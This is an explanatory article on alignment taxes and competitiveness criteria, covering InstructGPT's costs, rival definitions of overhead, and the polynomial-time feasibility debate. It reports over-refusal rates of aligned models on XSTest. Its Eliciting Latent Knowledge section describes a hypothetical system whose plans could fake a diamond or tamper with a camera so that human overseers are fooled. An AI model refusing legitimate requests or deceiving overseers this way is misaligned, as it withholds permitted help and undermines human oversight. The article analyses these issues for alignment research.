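# Competitiveness and overhead as criteria for judging alignment proposals

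## What does it cost to align an AI system?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. An alignment proposal describes a way to build or train such a system. Some proposals are routine practice, such as training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. Others are mainly theoretical, such as schemes for supervising systems whose work people can no longer check without help.

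Almost every alignment proposal requires extra computing power, paid human work, data, or time, or makes the finished system less capable. Researchers weigh this overhead when they compare proposals, since a company is unlikely to adopt a method that makes its product much more expensive or much worse than a rival's. They can measure the overhead of methods already in use, but for theoretical proposals they can usually describe only how it would grow as systems get larger, in a notation borrowed from computer science.

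### Where the costs arise

Alignment can add to the cost of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, at any of three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model with smaller and more carefully chosen data. In inference, the finished model runs, using computing power on every query.

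OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early case with published figures. It started as GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which was good at continuing a web page but poor at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired 40 contractors to help train it. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the language model by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts and no new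 human labels. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

For the largest model, the imitation and trial-and-error steps together added less than 2% to the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. The imitation step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the trial-and-error step took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. One petaflop/s-day is a day's output from a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second.

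People seem to have cost more than the final training runs. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, made a rough guess that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's. That includes contractors, researchers' time and software as well as computing. If the guess is about right, the final training runs were a small part of the total. Leike also thought that most of the expense depended little on the model's size, and that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar effort.

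OpenAI also spent about nine months on GPT-3 collecting prompts, demonstrations and rankings, training on each in turn and evaluating the result. By the start of 2023, it could produce a fairly good model with the same steps in three months, because it could reuse code and data. Leike did not expect this saving to last, because more capable models will do work that people struggle to evaluate, and the same steps will no longer be enough.

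Costs at inference recur with every query. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues tried to get good behaviour from a model without retraining it. They placed 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, 4,600 words in total, before each query. This text filled more than half of what their models could read at once. The researchers then found that they could train a model to behave the same way without the text, which replaced the added cost on every query with a single training cost per model.

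Alignment training can also reduce a model's performance. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by mixing some of the original pretraining objective back into the last training step. Tests that only score correct answers miss other losses. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites findings that alignment training makes a model's outputs less varied and its stated confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

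### The alignment tax and the unaligned baseline

Researchers call the total of these costs the alignment tax. The term goes back to a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI alignment* (given in 2019, published in 2020). Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* records the talk as the first known use and quotes his definition of the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with the term. Christiano saw two ways to reduce the tax: researchers can develop kinds of AI that are easier to align, or look for ways to turn existing algorithms into aligned versions that perform as well. In a comment under *AI alignment landscape*, the post in which Christiano shared his slides,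 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted that the tax in this scheme applies only to getting a system to try to do what people want, which is separate from making it competent.

*Aligning adds time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) had put a number on the idea two years earlier. It compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one that takes every shortcut and one that hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky held that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two years more, whichever is less. The extra time would go into longer testing, waiting for people to approve major steps, and building extra components such as a separate AI that inspects the first one. He supported this with examples from other kinds of engineering, such as NASA software that had almost no bugs but cost a hundred times the usual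 amount per line. These examples make a delay plausible, but the 50% figure isn't based on any AI project.

Leike's essay divides the alignment tax into three parts: performance taxes, development taxes (effort and expense) and time-to-deployment taxes. To measure any of them, researchers need to compare the aligned system with an unaligned baseline, the most capable system that a developer could build from the same ingredients without any work on alignment. Usually nobody has built that system, so researchers use a stand-in, and the choice of stand-in affects the result a good deal.

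A common choice is the model as it stood after pretraining. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax this way, as a difference between two scores on a set of general tests:

tax = score of the pretrained model − score of the safety-trained model

By some measures, a tax defined this way is negative. The contractors who judged InstructGPT preferred its outputs to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But a company indifferent to safety would still train its model to follow instructions, because customers want that. A more demanding baseline is a model trained to be useful but not trained for restraint. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) comes close to this by comparing aligned and unaligned versions of the same instruction-following models. On XSTest, a test for needless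 refusals, the aligned version of Google's Gemma 3 refused 15% of the English prompts and the unaligned version 1%. In Vietnamese, the figures were 21% and 1%. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the English figures were 7% and 8%, so this test showed no tax for English speakers, but the Arabic figures were 11% and 4%.

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* considers a more basic doubt about such figures, which is that RLHF may provide no meaningful safety once models become dangerous. Its low alignment tax would then be a poor guide to the tax of a method that works. The essay grants that this is a fair point.

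Test scores are also hard to compare with money. Leike suggested converting them into overhead, the percentage of extra computing an aligned model needs at inference to match the unaligned baseline's performance. If the aligned model matches the baseline only when it produces two answers to every query and keeps the better one, its overhead is 100%, and running it costs twice as much. Leike's second example was a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, which he put at 40%. A commenter on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a forum post about the essay, corrected this to 30%, because four times the cost on 10% of tasks plus the ordinary cost on the other 90% makes 130% of the original cost. The conversion works only where more computing restores the performance lost to alignment. More computing may do little for a model that refuses a legitimate request every time.

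### How costs grow

The overhead measured on one model may not hold for another. Askell and colleagues tested their long introductory text on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The text typically made small models worse at language and coding tests but left large ones performing about as well as before, so the overhead shrank with size. Another method's overhead could grow instead. Alignment researchers are most concerned about systems larger than any that exist yet, so they want to know how overhead depends on model size, which computer scientists have a standard way of describing.

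Let n be the size of a task, such as the number of names on a list. Reading the list once takes about n steps. Sorting it with a good method takes about n log n steps, where log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. Comparing every name with every other takes on the order of n² steps, and examining every selection of names takes 2ⁿ steps, because each extra name doubles the number of selections.

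| Growth rate | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| n log n | 33 | 664 | 9,966 |
| n² | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

A computer running a billion steps per second finishes the n² task for a thousand names in a thousandth of a second, but it would need about 40 trillion years to finish the 2ⁿ task for a hundred names. Because of gaps like this, many computer scientists treat running times bounded by a fixed power of n as practical and exponential ones as impractical, a convention known as the Cobham–Edmonds thesis.

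Big-O notation expresses growth rates without the details. To write that a cost f(n) is O(g(n)) is to claim that two fixed numbers exist, c and n₀, such that

f(n) ≤ c × g(n) for every n ≥ n₀.

For large enough tasks, the resources required never exceed some fixed multiple of g(n). The notation doesn't specify that multiple, called the constant factor c, or the task size n₀ from which the bound holds. This omission makes the notation useful, because a method's constant factor varies with the machine and programming language while its growth rate stays the same.

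The constant factors that big-O notation omits can matter in practice. Suppose that one method takes 1,000,000 × n steps and another takes n², where n is the number of items in the task. Only the first is O(n), so it has the better bound, but the second takes fewer steps for every task smaller than a million items. The method with the better growth rate takes fewer steps only above that size, called the crossover point, so a user whose tasks never reach it gains nothing from the better bound.

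### Three proposals at three sizes

Suppose a model costs 100 units to train without any alignment work, and there are three hypothetical proposals for aligning it. The first adds a fixed 50 units whatever the model's size. Leike thought most of InstructGPT's development cost would likewise have been the same for a larger model. The second proposal doubles the cost, perhaps by training an equally large second model to inspect the first. The third squares it, as might happen if the developer had to check every part of the training against every other part. The table shows the total cost under each proposal, with the overhead in brackets, for this model, a far smaller one and a far larger one.

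| Baseline cost | Adds 50 units | Doubles the cost | Squares the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 (5,000%) | 2 (100%) | 1 (0%) |
| 100 | 150 (50%) | 200 (100%) | 10,000 (9,900%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 (0.005%) | 2,000,000 (100%) | 1,000,000,000,000 (99,999,900%) |

For the smallest model, the squaring proposal adds no overhead, while the fixed addition is prohibitively large. Doubling adds less than squaring for any baseline above 2 units, and the fixed addition adds less than doubling for any baseline above 50, so at 100 units the order is reversed. At a million units the ranking is the same as at 100, but the fixed addition is negligible, and the squaring proposal requires as many units as a million unaligned models.

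A researcher who tested the three proposals only on one-unit models would choose the worst one for large systems. Comparing growth rates would prevent that mistake but settle little else. In big-O terms, the first two proposals fall in the same class because both keep the total within a fixed multiple of the baseline once the baseline passes 50 units. Yet for the largest model, one adds almost nothing and the other adds a million units. Researchers who set standards for a competitive proposal, one with low enough overhead that developers give up little by using it, draw finer distinctions. Some want the overhead to become negligible relative to the baseline as systems grow, some accept a constant factor, and others accept any fixed power of the baseline. The fixed addition meets the strictest standard, doubling meets the middle one, and squaring meets only the loosest.

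Even the strictest standard doesn't limit the cost of aligning a particular system. If the fixed overhead were 50 billion units instead of 50, it would still become negligible relative to training cost for large enough systems, but aligning the million-unit model would cost about 50,000 times as much as training it. The squaring rule doesn't settle the cost either, because its result depends on the choice of unit. If a unit is a million dollars, the 100-unit model costs $100 million to train without the proposal and $10 billion with it. If a unit is a thousand dollars, the same model costs $10 trillion to train with the proposal. Cost grows with the square of the baseline in both cases.

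Theoretical alignment proposals usually come with bounds of this sort, with constants that are unstated and often unknown. But a developer has one system to train and a budget for it. When does a bound on how overhead grows also guarantee that the developer can afford it?

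## What does it mean for an alignment proposal to be competitive?

Researchers broadly agree that a proposal is competitive if its overhead is low enough for developers to use it, but they disagree about how to judge this. Some look at how the overhead changes as AI systems grow. Others ask whether a team using the proposal could keep up with its rivals, which depends on the rivals as well as on the proposal. A proposal can therefore meet one definition and fail another, and writing all the definitions in one notation makes it easier to see where this happens.

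### Overhead as a function of cost

Suppose that the unaligned baseline costs C, and that the cheapest equally capable system a developer could build with the proposal costs A(C). The overhead is the difference as a share of the baseline:

h(C) = (A(C) − C) / C

If the baseline requires 200 units and the aligned system requires 250, then h(200) is 0.25. Definitions based on growth differ in how they limit h(C) as C increases. In the table, k is any fixed number, and each limit only has to hold when C is large enough.

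| Kind of overhead | Limit on h(C) |
|---|---|
| Vanishing | tends to 0 |
| Constant-factor | at most k |
| Logarithmic | at most k × log C |
| Polynomial | at most Cᵏ |

Each limit is looser than the one above it, so anyone who accepts polynomial overhead also accepts the other three kinds. Overhead would be logarithmic if each doubling of the baseline required one more round of checks, with each round adding overhead equal to 1% of the baseline.

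Vanishing overhead means that the overhead eventually stays below any given percentage, however small, as the baseline grows. The absolute amount that alignment adds can still increase. If alignment adds √C units to a baseline of C units, the addition rises from a thousand units to a million as the baseline grows from a million to a trillion, but the overhead falls from 0.1% to 0.0001%. The overhead can also fall very slowly. If alignment adds C / log₂ C units, the overhead is about 5% at a baseline of a million units and still 2.5% at a trillion.

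### Keeping up with an improving benchmark

Christiano set the strictest of the standards in common use. He would count an alignment strategy as a success if the extra resources it required grew sublinearly, or more slowly than the baseline. Under this standard, the share of total resources going to alignment research and run-time overhead should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. If h is overhead as a fraction of the baseline, that share is h / (1 + h), so at 100% overhead it is one half. The share tends to zero exactly when h does, so his standard requires overhead to vanish relative to the baseline. In an online exchange, he had asked for a constant amount of extra work however large the project, but he withdrew this as too strong.

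Christiano's standard covers research as well as computing, but a method that took decades to find could still meet it, as long as developers didn't have to repeat the search for each new system. He also hoped that alignment would need no extra engineering in each field of use, require little additional data, and leave developers free to use any technique. A proposal that rules out a technique may not disadvantage developers now, but it may put them far behind later if the best systems turn out to depend on that technique.

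In his slides *Scalable AI control* (2017), Christiano compared a benchmark AI with its "aligned analog", built from the same ingredients. The analog should be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and remain so as the ingredients improve. He noted that each possible AI design poses a different problem.

Christiano's example was reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). His slides sketch a short program that imports a reinforcement learning algorithm, takes a human expert as input, and returns a "hopefully aligned agent". The expert first trains a weak agent. The expert and agent then work together, with more time to think, to find better decisions than the agent would make alone, and the process repeats. A developer with a better learning algorithm would import that one instead and leave the rest of the program unchanged. Christiano listed several unsolved problems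 with the scheme, including that the expert and agent together must outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned.

The condition about improving ingredients accounts for changes in method, which h(C) leaves out. A baseline can become more expensive because developers spend more on the same method or because they switch to another. A proposal whose overhead vanishes for one method may not work at all for the next.

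Christiano was less strict in *Scalable AI control*, an essay with the same title as the slides, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He wrote there that a technique "would seem great" if it made future AI systems 1% harder to deploy, or if it took a constant amount of work to apply to new problems. A permanent 1% is a constant-factor overhead, so it fails the sublinear standard at every scale. He wanted to exclude proposals there that relied on insights nobody had yet had, or on an amount of work that was unknown or was large relative to all AI research. It seems fairest to read the sublinear standard as his ideal, with some small constant overheads also acceptable.

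The same mixture appears in an overhead requirement for one research problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose forecasts look good. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. People watching the camera couldn't tell, but the predictor's calculations would reflect what had happened. The problem is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions truthfully about the information in those calculations.

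Christiano and colleagues called a solution competitive if it uses "only a small amount more computation than training the unaligned benchmark". A footnote adds that this amount would ideally grow sublinearly. Their formal statement of the problem has separate conditions for three kinds of cost:

- Training the modified model takes a similar amount of computation.
- The finished model runs in a similar time.
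- When nobody asks it a question, the model does its original task about as well as before.

Christiano and colleagues put no number on "small" or "similar", but the requirement still rules out at least one strategy, having AI assistants do science until people understand enough to label the difficult cases correctly. They objected that an assistant able to teach people everything the predictor had learned might need much more computation to train than the predictor itself. They compared a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. This objection would disappear if the amount of computation didn't matter, though the strategy might have other faults.

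The requirement also leaves much more room to change the reporter than the predictor. Suppose the predictor takes 100 units of compute to train and the reporter takes 10, an overhead of 10%. Doubling the reporter's training compute would raise the overhead to 20%, whereas doubling the predictor's would raise it to 110%.

### Keeping up with rivals

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and split it into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training-competitive if a team (or group of teams) with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without completely losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

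Suppose a team needs 24 months to build an unaligned system and its closest rival needs 30. The team can adopt any alignment proposal that adds less than six months, or 25%, to its building time and still finish first. This test depends on the size of the team's lead and on the overhead at a single value of C, for the system the team is about to build. It doesn't depend on how h(C) would behave for larger systems. A team without a lead could adopt only proposals that add almost no time.

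Hubinger scored each of his eleven proposals on both measures. One proposal, microscope AI, starts with a model trained only to make predictions about a body of data. Researchers use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a model, to check that it isn't searching for ways to achieve some goal and to find out what it has learned. People then use that knowledge to make decisions themselves, instead of asking the AI to act.

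On training competitiveness, Hubinger thought developers could probably train powerful predictors at a competitive cost, given the success of GPT-2. He was unsure whether extracting their knowledge would also be competitive, because that depends on how good the transparency tools are.

He called performance competitiveness "perhaps the biggest question mark" for this proposal. Microscope AI couldn't do work that needs fine motor control, or make the many small decisions for which hiring a person would be too expensive. It might do well if advanced AI were mainly used for a small number of important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or an AI researcher. Keeping a person involved would then be cheap, and some customers might pay extra for it. In the notation above, h(C) might be small for advice to executives but not exist for controlling a robot hand, since no amount of extra spending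 would make microscope AI equal to the baseline there.

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes competitiveness in performance, cost and timing, each of which is a matter of degree. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems or better, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if it can be ready sooner or not much later.

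Competitiveness also compares a developer's aligned system with what real competitors build, while overhead compares it with the unaligned system the same developer could have built. Suppose a rival spends 100 units on an unaligned system and a more efficient developer could build an equally good one for 60. With a 50% overhead, the aligned version costs this developer 90, which is still less than the rival spends. A less efficient developer could have no overhead and still spend more than the rival.

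The most important kind of competitiveness depends on the scenario. In one that Kokotajlo describes, an AI system in a single laboratory suddenly starts improving so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A rival project whose system was twice as capable and half the price would still lose if it took 100 days longer. In another, AI agents take over the world economy over several decades, so cost and performance determine which designs spread, and being first is mostly irrelevant.

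Kokotajlo then applied the distinctions to some proposals. He thought value learning, which he described as training state-of-the-art systems to have human values, would be hard to get right and therefore late, but would add little cost and lose little performance once it worked. That would suit the gradual scenario. Iterated distillation and amplification trains an AI to imitate people and then scales it up in steps intended to keep it aligned. He expected it to be ready sooner but to be more expensive and less capable, drawbacks that would matter less in the sudden scenario. He described these as quick judgements to illustrate the terms, and they are weak evidence about the proposals. But if he was even roughly right, value learning is competitive on cost but not on date, and knowing its overhead wouldn't be enough to tell which of the two will matter.

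### Measuring lost performance

Leike's three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* resemble Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness, but they use a different comparison. Leike compared a model with its own unaligned version, and his time-to-deployment tax measures the time from the pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one. Kokotajlo considered value learning late because researchers might need years to get it to work at all. Leike's tax would mostly exclude those years.

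It is also hard to decide which research counts toward the development tax. Leike suggested that the whole alignment community's work could count as a development tax on artificial general intelligence, but he wouldn't count work on a general solution toward the tax on today's models, which don't need one. Christiano includes research in his sublinear standard but doesn't specify whose budget it belongs to, so two people could apply the standard to the same method and get different values of h(C).

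Leike defined the performance tax separately for each capability and measured it as extra compute at inference. A model might need no extra compute for arithmetic but 100% more for translation. Combining such figures into a single overhead requires deciding how much weight to give each capability.

Even for a single capability, the tax can depend on how the developer organises the work. Take a thousand queries to Leike's model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks:

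- If the developer can pick out the hundred difficult queries in advance, they take 400 runs and the other 900 take one each. The total is 1,300, a tax of 30%.
- If the developer runs every query once, throws away the hundred weak answers and produces four new ones for each, the total is 1,400, a tax of 40%.

Leike's figure of 40% is therefore right if the developer reruns the difficult queries, but too high if the developer identifies them in advance. In general, if a share p of tasks needs r runs each, the tax is p × r when those runs are added to the initial run and p × (r − 1) when they replace it.

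The difference hardly matters when r is large. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, carefully vetted AI agents for the few actions that could lead to catastrophe, and estimates that a hundredfold tax on 0.1% of actions adds roughly 10% overall. For this example, the formulas give 9.9% and 10%. Neither figure includes the overhead of identifying the dangerous actions, and the argument depends on doing so reliably.

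These percentages are also values of h(C) for one system at one time. If p and r stay the same as systems grow, the overhead is a constant factor and never vanishes. If people give more capable systems a larger share of dangerous work, the overhead will rise. Leike didn't set a level at which a tax becomes too high. He wanted taxes to be as low as possible in competitive markets, though he thought much higher taxes would be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research.

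### Where the definitions disagree

The next table shows which kinds of overhead each definition allows. Each column covers only overhead that exceeds the stricter limit to its left. Researchers borrow the two looser standards, constant-factor and polynomial, from computer science.

| Definition | Vanishing | Constant-factor | Logarithmic | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's sublinear standard | Yes | No | No | No |
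| *Eliciting latent knowledge* | Yes | If small | No | No |
| Constant-factor standard | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Polynomial standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hubinger's training competitiveness | Depends on the lead | Depends on the lead | Depends on the lead | Depends on the lead |
| Kokotajlo's cost competitiveness | Depends on rivals | Depends on rivals | Depends on rivals | Depends on rivals |
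| Leike's performance tax | No limit set | No limit set | No limit set | No limit set |

The first four rows describe what happens for large enough systems. For a system of a given size, the verdicts can be reversed. Here are four invented proposals, one of each kind, with their overheads at two sizes:

| Kind of overhead | h(C) | C = 1 million | C = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | 1,000 / √C | 100% | 0.1% |
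| Constant-factor | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Logarithmic | 0.01 × log C | 20% | 40% |
| Polynomial | 0.01 × the tenth root of C | 4% | 16% |

Suppose that overhead delays a project in proportion to its cost, and that a team's lead is a quarter of its building time. If the team's baseline costs a million units, it can adopt any proposal without losing its lead except the one with vanishing overhead, which is the only one that meets Christiano's sublinear standard. The polynomial proposal, which only the loosest standard would allow, adds the least cost. At a trillion units, the vanishing-overhead proposal adds by far the least, and only the logarithmic one would delay the team by more than its lead. The polynomial proposal adds more cost than the logarithmic one only once the baseline approaches 10¹⁸ units.

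Overhead can also rise before it falls. *Safety tax functions* plots the safety investment a dangerous technology requires against the technology's capability. Some problems have a solution that takes almost no resources to apply once found. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because each advance creates new weaknesses. Many are a mixture, and the essay notes that even error-correcting codes, which solve the problem of noisy signals, permanently reduce efficiency slightly. By Christiano's sublinear standard, that overhead would count as a failure unless it became proportionally smaller as systems grew.

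The essay's typical curve starts low, because weak technology needs little protection, peaks while researchers are still learning how to make the technology safe, and then settles at a long-run level. The essay guesses that the height of the peak matters most in making it hard for developers to coordinate on spending enough on safety, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts. It ranks the long-run level last, which is the only part of the curve that an asymptotic bound describes.

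## Why do computer scientists treat polynomial time as feasible, and who objects?

The polynomial standard for alignment overhead is based on the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which treats polynomial running times as practical. The thesis is named after Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds. In separate 1965 papers, they offered polynomial time as a useful way to sort problems but warned readers not to equate it with practicality. Later debate has mostly been about how far to trust the thesis.

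### What Cobham and Edmonds proposed

Alan Cobham, a researcher at IBM, first presented *The intrinsic computational difficulty of functions* as a talk in Jerusalem in 1964. He asked whether multiplying is harder than adding, regardless of the machine or method. He pointed out that the time needed to add, multiply, divide or take a square root grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the numbers, and he suggested studying the class of all functions with this property. Computer scientists now call the corresponding class of yes-or-no problems P.

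The mathematician Jack Edmonds came to the same idea through one particular problem. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined by edges. A matching is a selection of edges that share no vertices, as when people pair off with others they are willing to work with. Edmonds wanted the matching with the most edges. Trying every selection would find it, but if 100 people are all willing to work with each other, there are 4,950 possible pairs and about 10¹⁴⁹⁰ selections. His paper *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (1965) describes a method that takes at most about n⁴ steps for n vertices, or 100 million steps for 100 people. The bound is the product of four factors, each at most n: the number of search trees, the extensions of each tree, the edges traced back after each extension, and the additional labelling work.

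Edmonds added a section headed "Digression" to explain how his algorithm improved on the finite method that already existed. He called an algorithm "good" if its difficulty increased "only algebraically" (that is, polynomially) with the size of the problem. He thought growth rate was a fair test because nobody could rig it by making an algorithm artificially slow on small problems. But he considered other criteria equally valuable. He also thought this one was rough in practice, because the problems anyone would ever consider have a limited size. He wrote that many of the best algorithmic ideas of the time would suffer from "theoretical pedantry" about the criterion.

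Cobham was cautious too. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes his remark that in this subject "the physical aspects of the computation process are here of predominant concern". The remark left open whether new kinds of machine might change what counts as feasible.

Later writers turned these suggestions into the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a function is feasibly computable if and only if some reasonable machine computes it in O(nᵏ) steps for a fixed k. The thesis therefore claims both that people can solve every polynomial-time problem in practice and that they can solve no others. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, point out that neither Cobham nor Edmonds went that far. The logician Yuri Gurevich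 rejected both claims in a short note, *Feasible Functions* (1993).

Nobody can prove the thesis, because "feasible" has no exact meaning. Ladha and colleagues mention property testing, where specialists try to judge a large object from a small sample and consider even reading the whole input too slow. They also discuss the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Most people would call computing the nth number easy, but complexity theorists measure the input by the number of digits in n, and if n has 60 binary digits, the answer can fill 100 petabytes. Defenders therefore have to argue that P is the best exact substitute for a vague idea, and they have three main arguments.

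### Independence of the machine

The number of steps an algorithm takes depends on what counts as a step. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. To check whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards, a machine with one tape has to move back and forth between the ends of the word, which takes on the order of n² steps. A machine with a second tape can copy the word and compare the two versions, reading one of them backwards, in on the order of n steps.

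Such differences are limited, however. Ladha and colleagues cite proofs that if a random-access machine (a model close to a real computer, able to jump to any place in memory) takes T steps, a Turing machine with several tapes can do the same work in about T³ steps. A one-tape machine can simulate the several-tape machine in the square of that time. An n² method for the random-access machine therefore takes at most about n¹² steps on a single tape. The same problems can be solved in polynomial time on all three machines, even though the problems solvable in n² steps differ. Many computer scientists believe that this holds for every "reasonable" machine, a claim known as the extended Church–Turing thesis.

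One objection is that "reasonable" is itself vague. Theorists exclude a machine that adds arbitrarily large numbers in one step, because real computers take longer to add longer numbers. Quantum computers are harder to exclude. Peter Shor's algorithm would factor whole numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, counts this in the distinction's favour, because the distinction doesn't depend on most details of the machine but still reflects a change this large.

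A more serious objection is that P gains its independence by ignoring differences that matter to users. Algorithms that take n² and n¹² steps both count as polynomial. For a million items, at a billion steps per second, the first would finish its 10¹² steps in about 17 minutes, while the second would take more than 10⁵⁵ years.

Some researchers have defined the class of polynomial-time functions without mentioning machines. Cobham built his functions from a few simple operations and a restricted form of repetition. A procedure can repeat once for each digit of its input, instead of once for each unit of the input's value, and its outputs must stay below a bound already available in the system. The functions built this way are exactly the polynomial-time ones. Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook later replaced the explicit bound with a rule that a procedure may use its own results as data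 but not to decide how many times to repeat something else. Leivant, in *A Foundational Delineation of Computational Feasibility*, arrived at the same class from a logic that treats infinite sets as always growing and never complete. He thought computer scientists had until then identified feasibility with polynomial time mainly on "practical and circumstantial grounds".

A class that such different definitions all describe is unlikely to be an accident of notation. But the definitions all include functions that take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to compute, so their agreement is better evidence that P is a natural class than that its members are practical to compute.

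### Combining feasible procedures

If two tasks are feasible, doing one after the other should be feasible, and so should using one as a subroutine of the other. Polynomial time allows this. A program that takes n² steps and calls an n² subroutine at every step takes about n⁴ steps, which is still polynomial but exceeds a narrower limit such as quadratic time. Ladha and colleagues cite a theorem that polynomial-time functions form the smallest class that includes the quadratic-time functions and allows such combinations. So anyone who accepts that n² is feasible, and that combining feasible procedures always gives a feasible procedure, has to accept every polynomial as feasible.

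The second premise is easy to doubt. Suppose that ten programs each take n² steps on an input of size n and produce an output as long as their running time allows. If each takes the previous one's output as its input, the last needs on the order of n¹⁰²⁴ steps. Ladha and colleagues recount a similar puzzle from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which repeating a seemingly harmless step also leads to an absurd result. If we can count up to a number, it seems we can also count up to the next one, yet some numbers are clearly too large to count up to.

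Programmers routinely combine procedures without such large increases in running time, because they seldom nest them deeply and outputs are usually much shorter than the worst case allows. Closure is convenient for theorists, who can combine algorithms without recalculating exponents, but it doesn't guarantee that the combination will run in a reasonable time.

### Exponents that fall

The most practical argument is empirical. Polynomial-time problems that people care about usually turn out to have small exponents, and the exponents tend to fall once someone finds a first polynomial algorithm. Ladha and colleagues give three histories of this, including one for matching. The table applies the bounds to a graph with V = 10,000 vertices and E = 100,000 edges, assuming a constant factor of 1 and a billion steps per second.

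| Method | Bound | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every selection | 2ᴱ | about 10³⁰¹⁰³ | – |
| Edmonds, 1965 | V² × E | 10¹³ | 2.8 hours |
| Gabow, 1976 | V × E | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| Micali and Vazirani, 1980 | √V × E | 10⁷ | 0.01 seconds |

Ladha and colleagues report no improvement on the last bound in the four decades since. By then, though, the problem was already cheap.

Polynomial factoring took longer. It means splitting an expression with whole-number coefficients into simpler ones, as x² − 5x + 6 splits into (x − 2)(x − 3). Methods dating back to the eighteenth century took on the order of 2ᵐ steps to look for a factor of degree m or less. In 1982, Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász found a polynomial-time method based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ladha and colleagues put its original bound at about n⁸ steps for an expression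 of degree n, soon reduced to n⁶, and the best current bound at about n³. For degree 100, the bound fell from 10¹⁶ steps to a million, which at a billion steps per second is a drop from about four months to a thousandth of a second.

The 1982 method was too slow to use at first, so software kept using Hans Zassenhaus's older method, which takes exponential time in the worst case. That changed only after 2002, when Mark van Hoeij applied lattices to the step that made the older method exponential.

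Ladha and colleagues draw a general lesson from these cases. A problem usually enters P because someone has understood something new about it, and refining a method is much easier than discovering the first one. They call this a social phenomenon and an empirical argument, because the mathematics doesn't require it. The time hierarchy theorem shows that for every k there are problems in P that no algorithm can solve in fewer than about nᵏ steps. The reply is that theorists construct these problems to be hard, and nobody has any other use for them.

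Some problems of practical interest are exceptions. A commenter on the post at Computational Complexity mentions an algorithm by Joseph O'Rourke and Geetika Tewari that divides certain polygons into rectangles that are not too thin, a task relevant to chip design, in O(n⁴²) steps. According to the commenter, O'Rourke and Tewari tried and failed to reach n⁴¹. Such extreme cases seem rare, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* reports very few problems in P for which continued work has failed to produce a constant below 1,000 and an exponent below 7. But even an algorithm within those limits can be impractical. At a billion steps per second, one that takes 1,000 × n⁶ steps would need over 30,000 years for an input of size 1,000.

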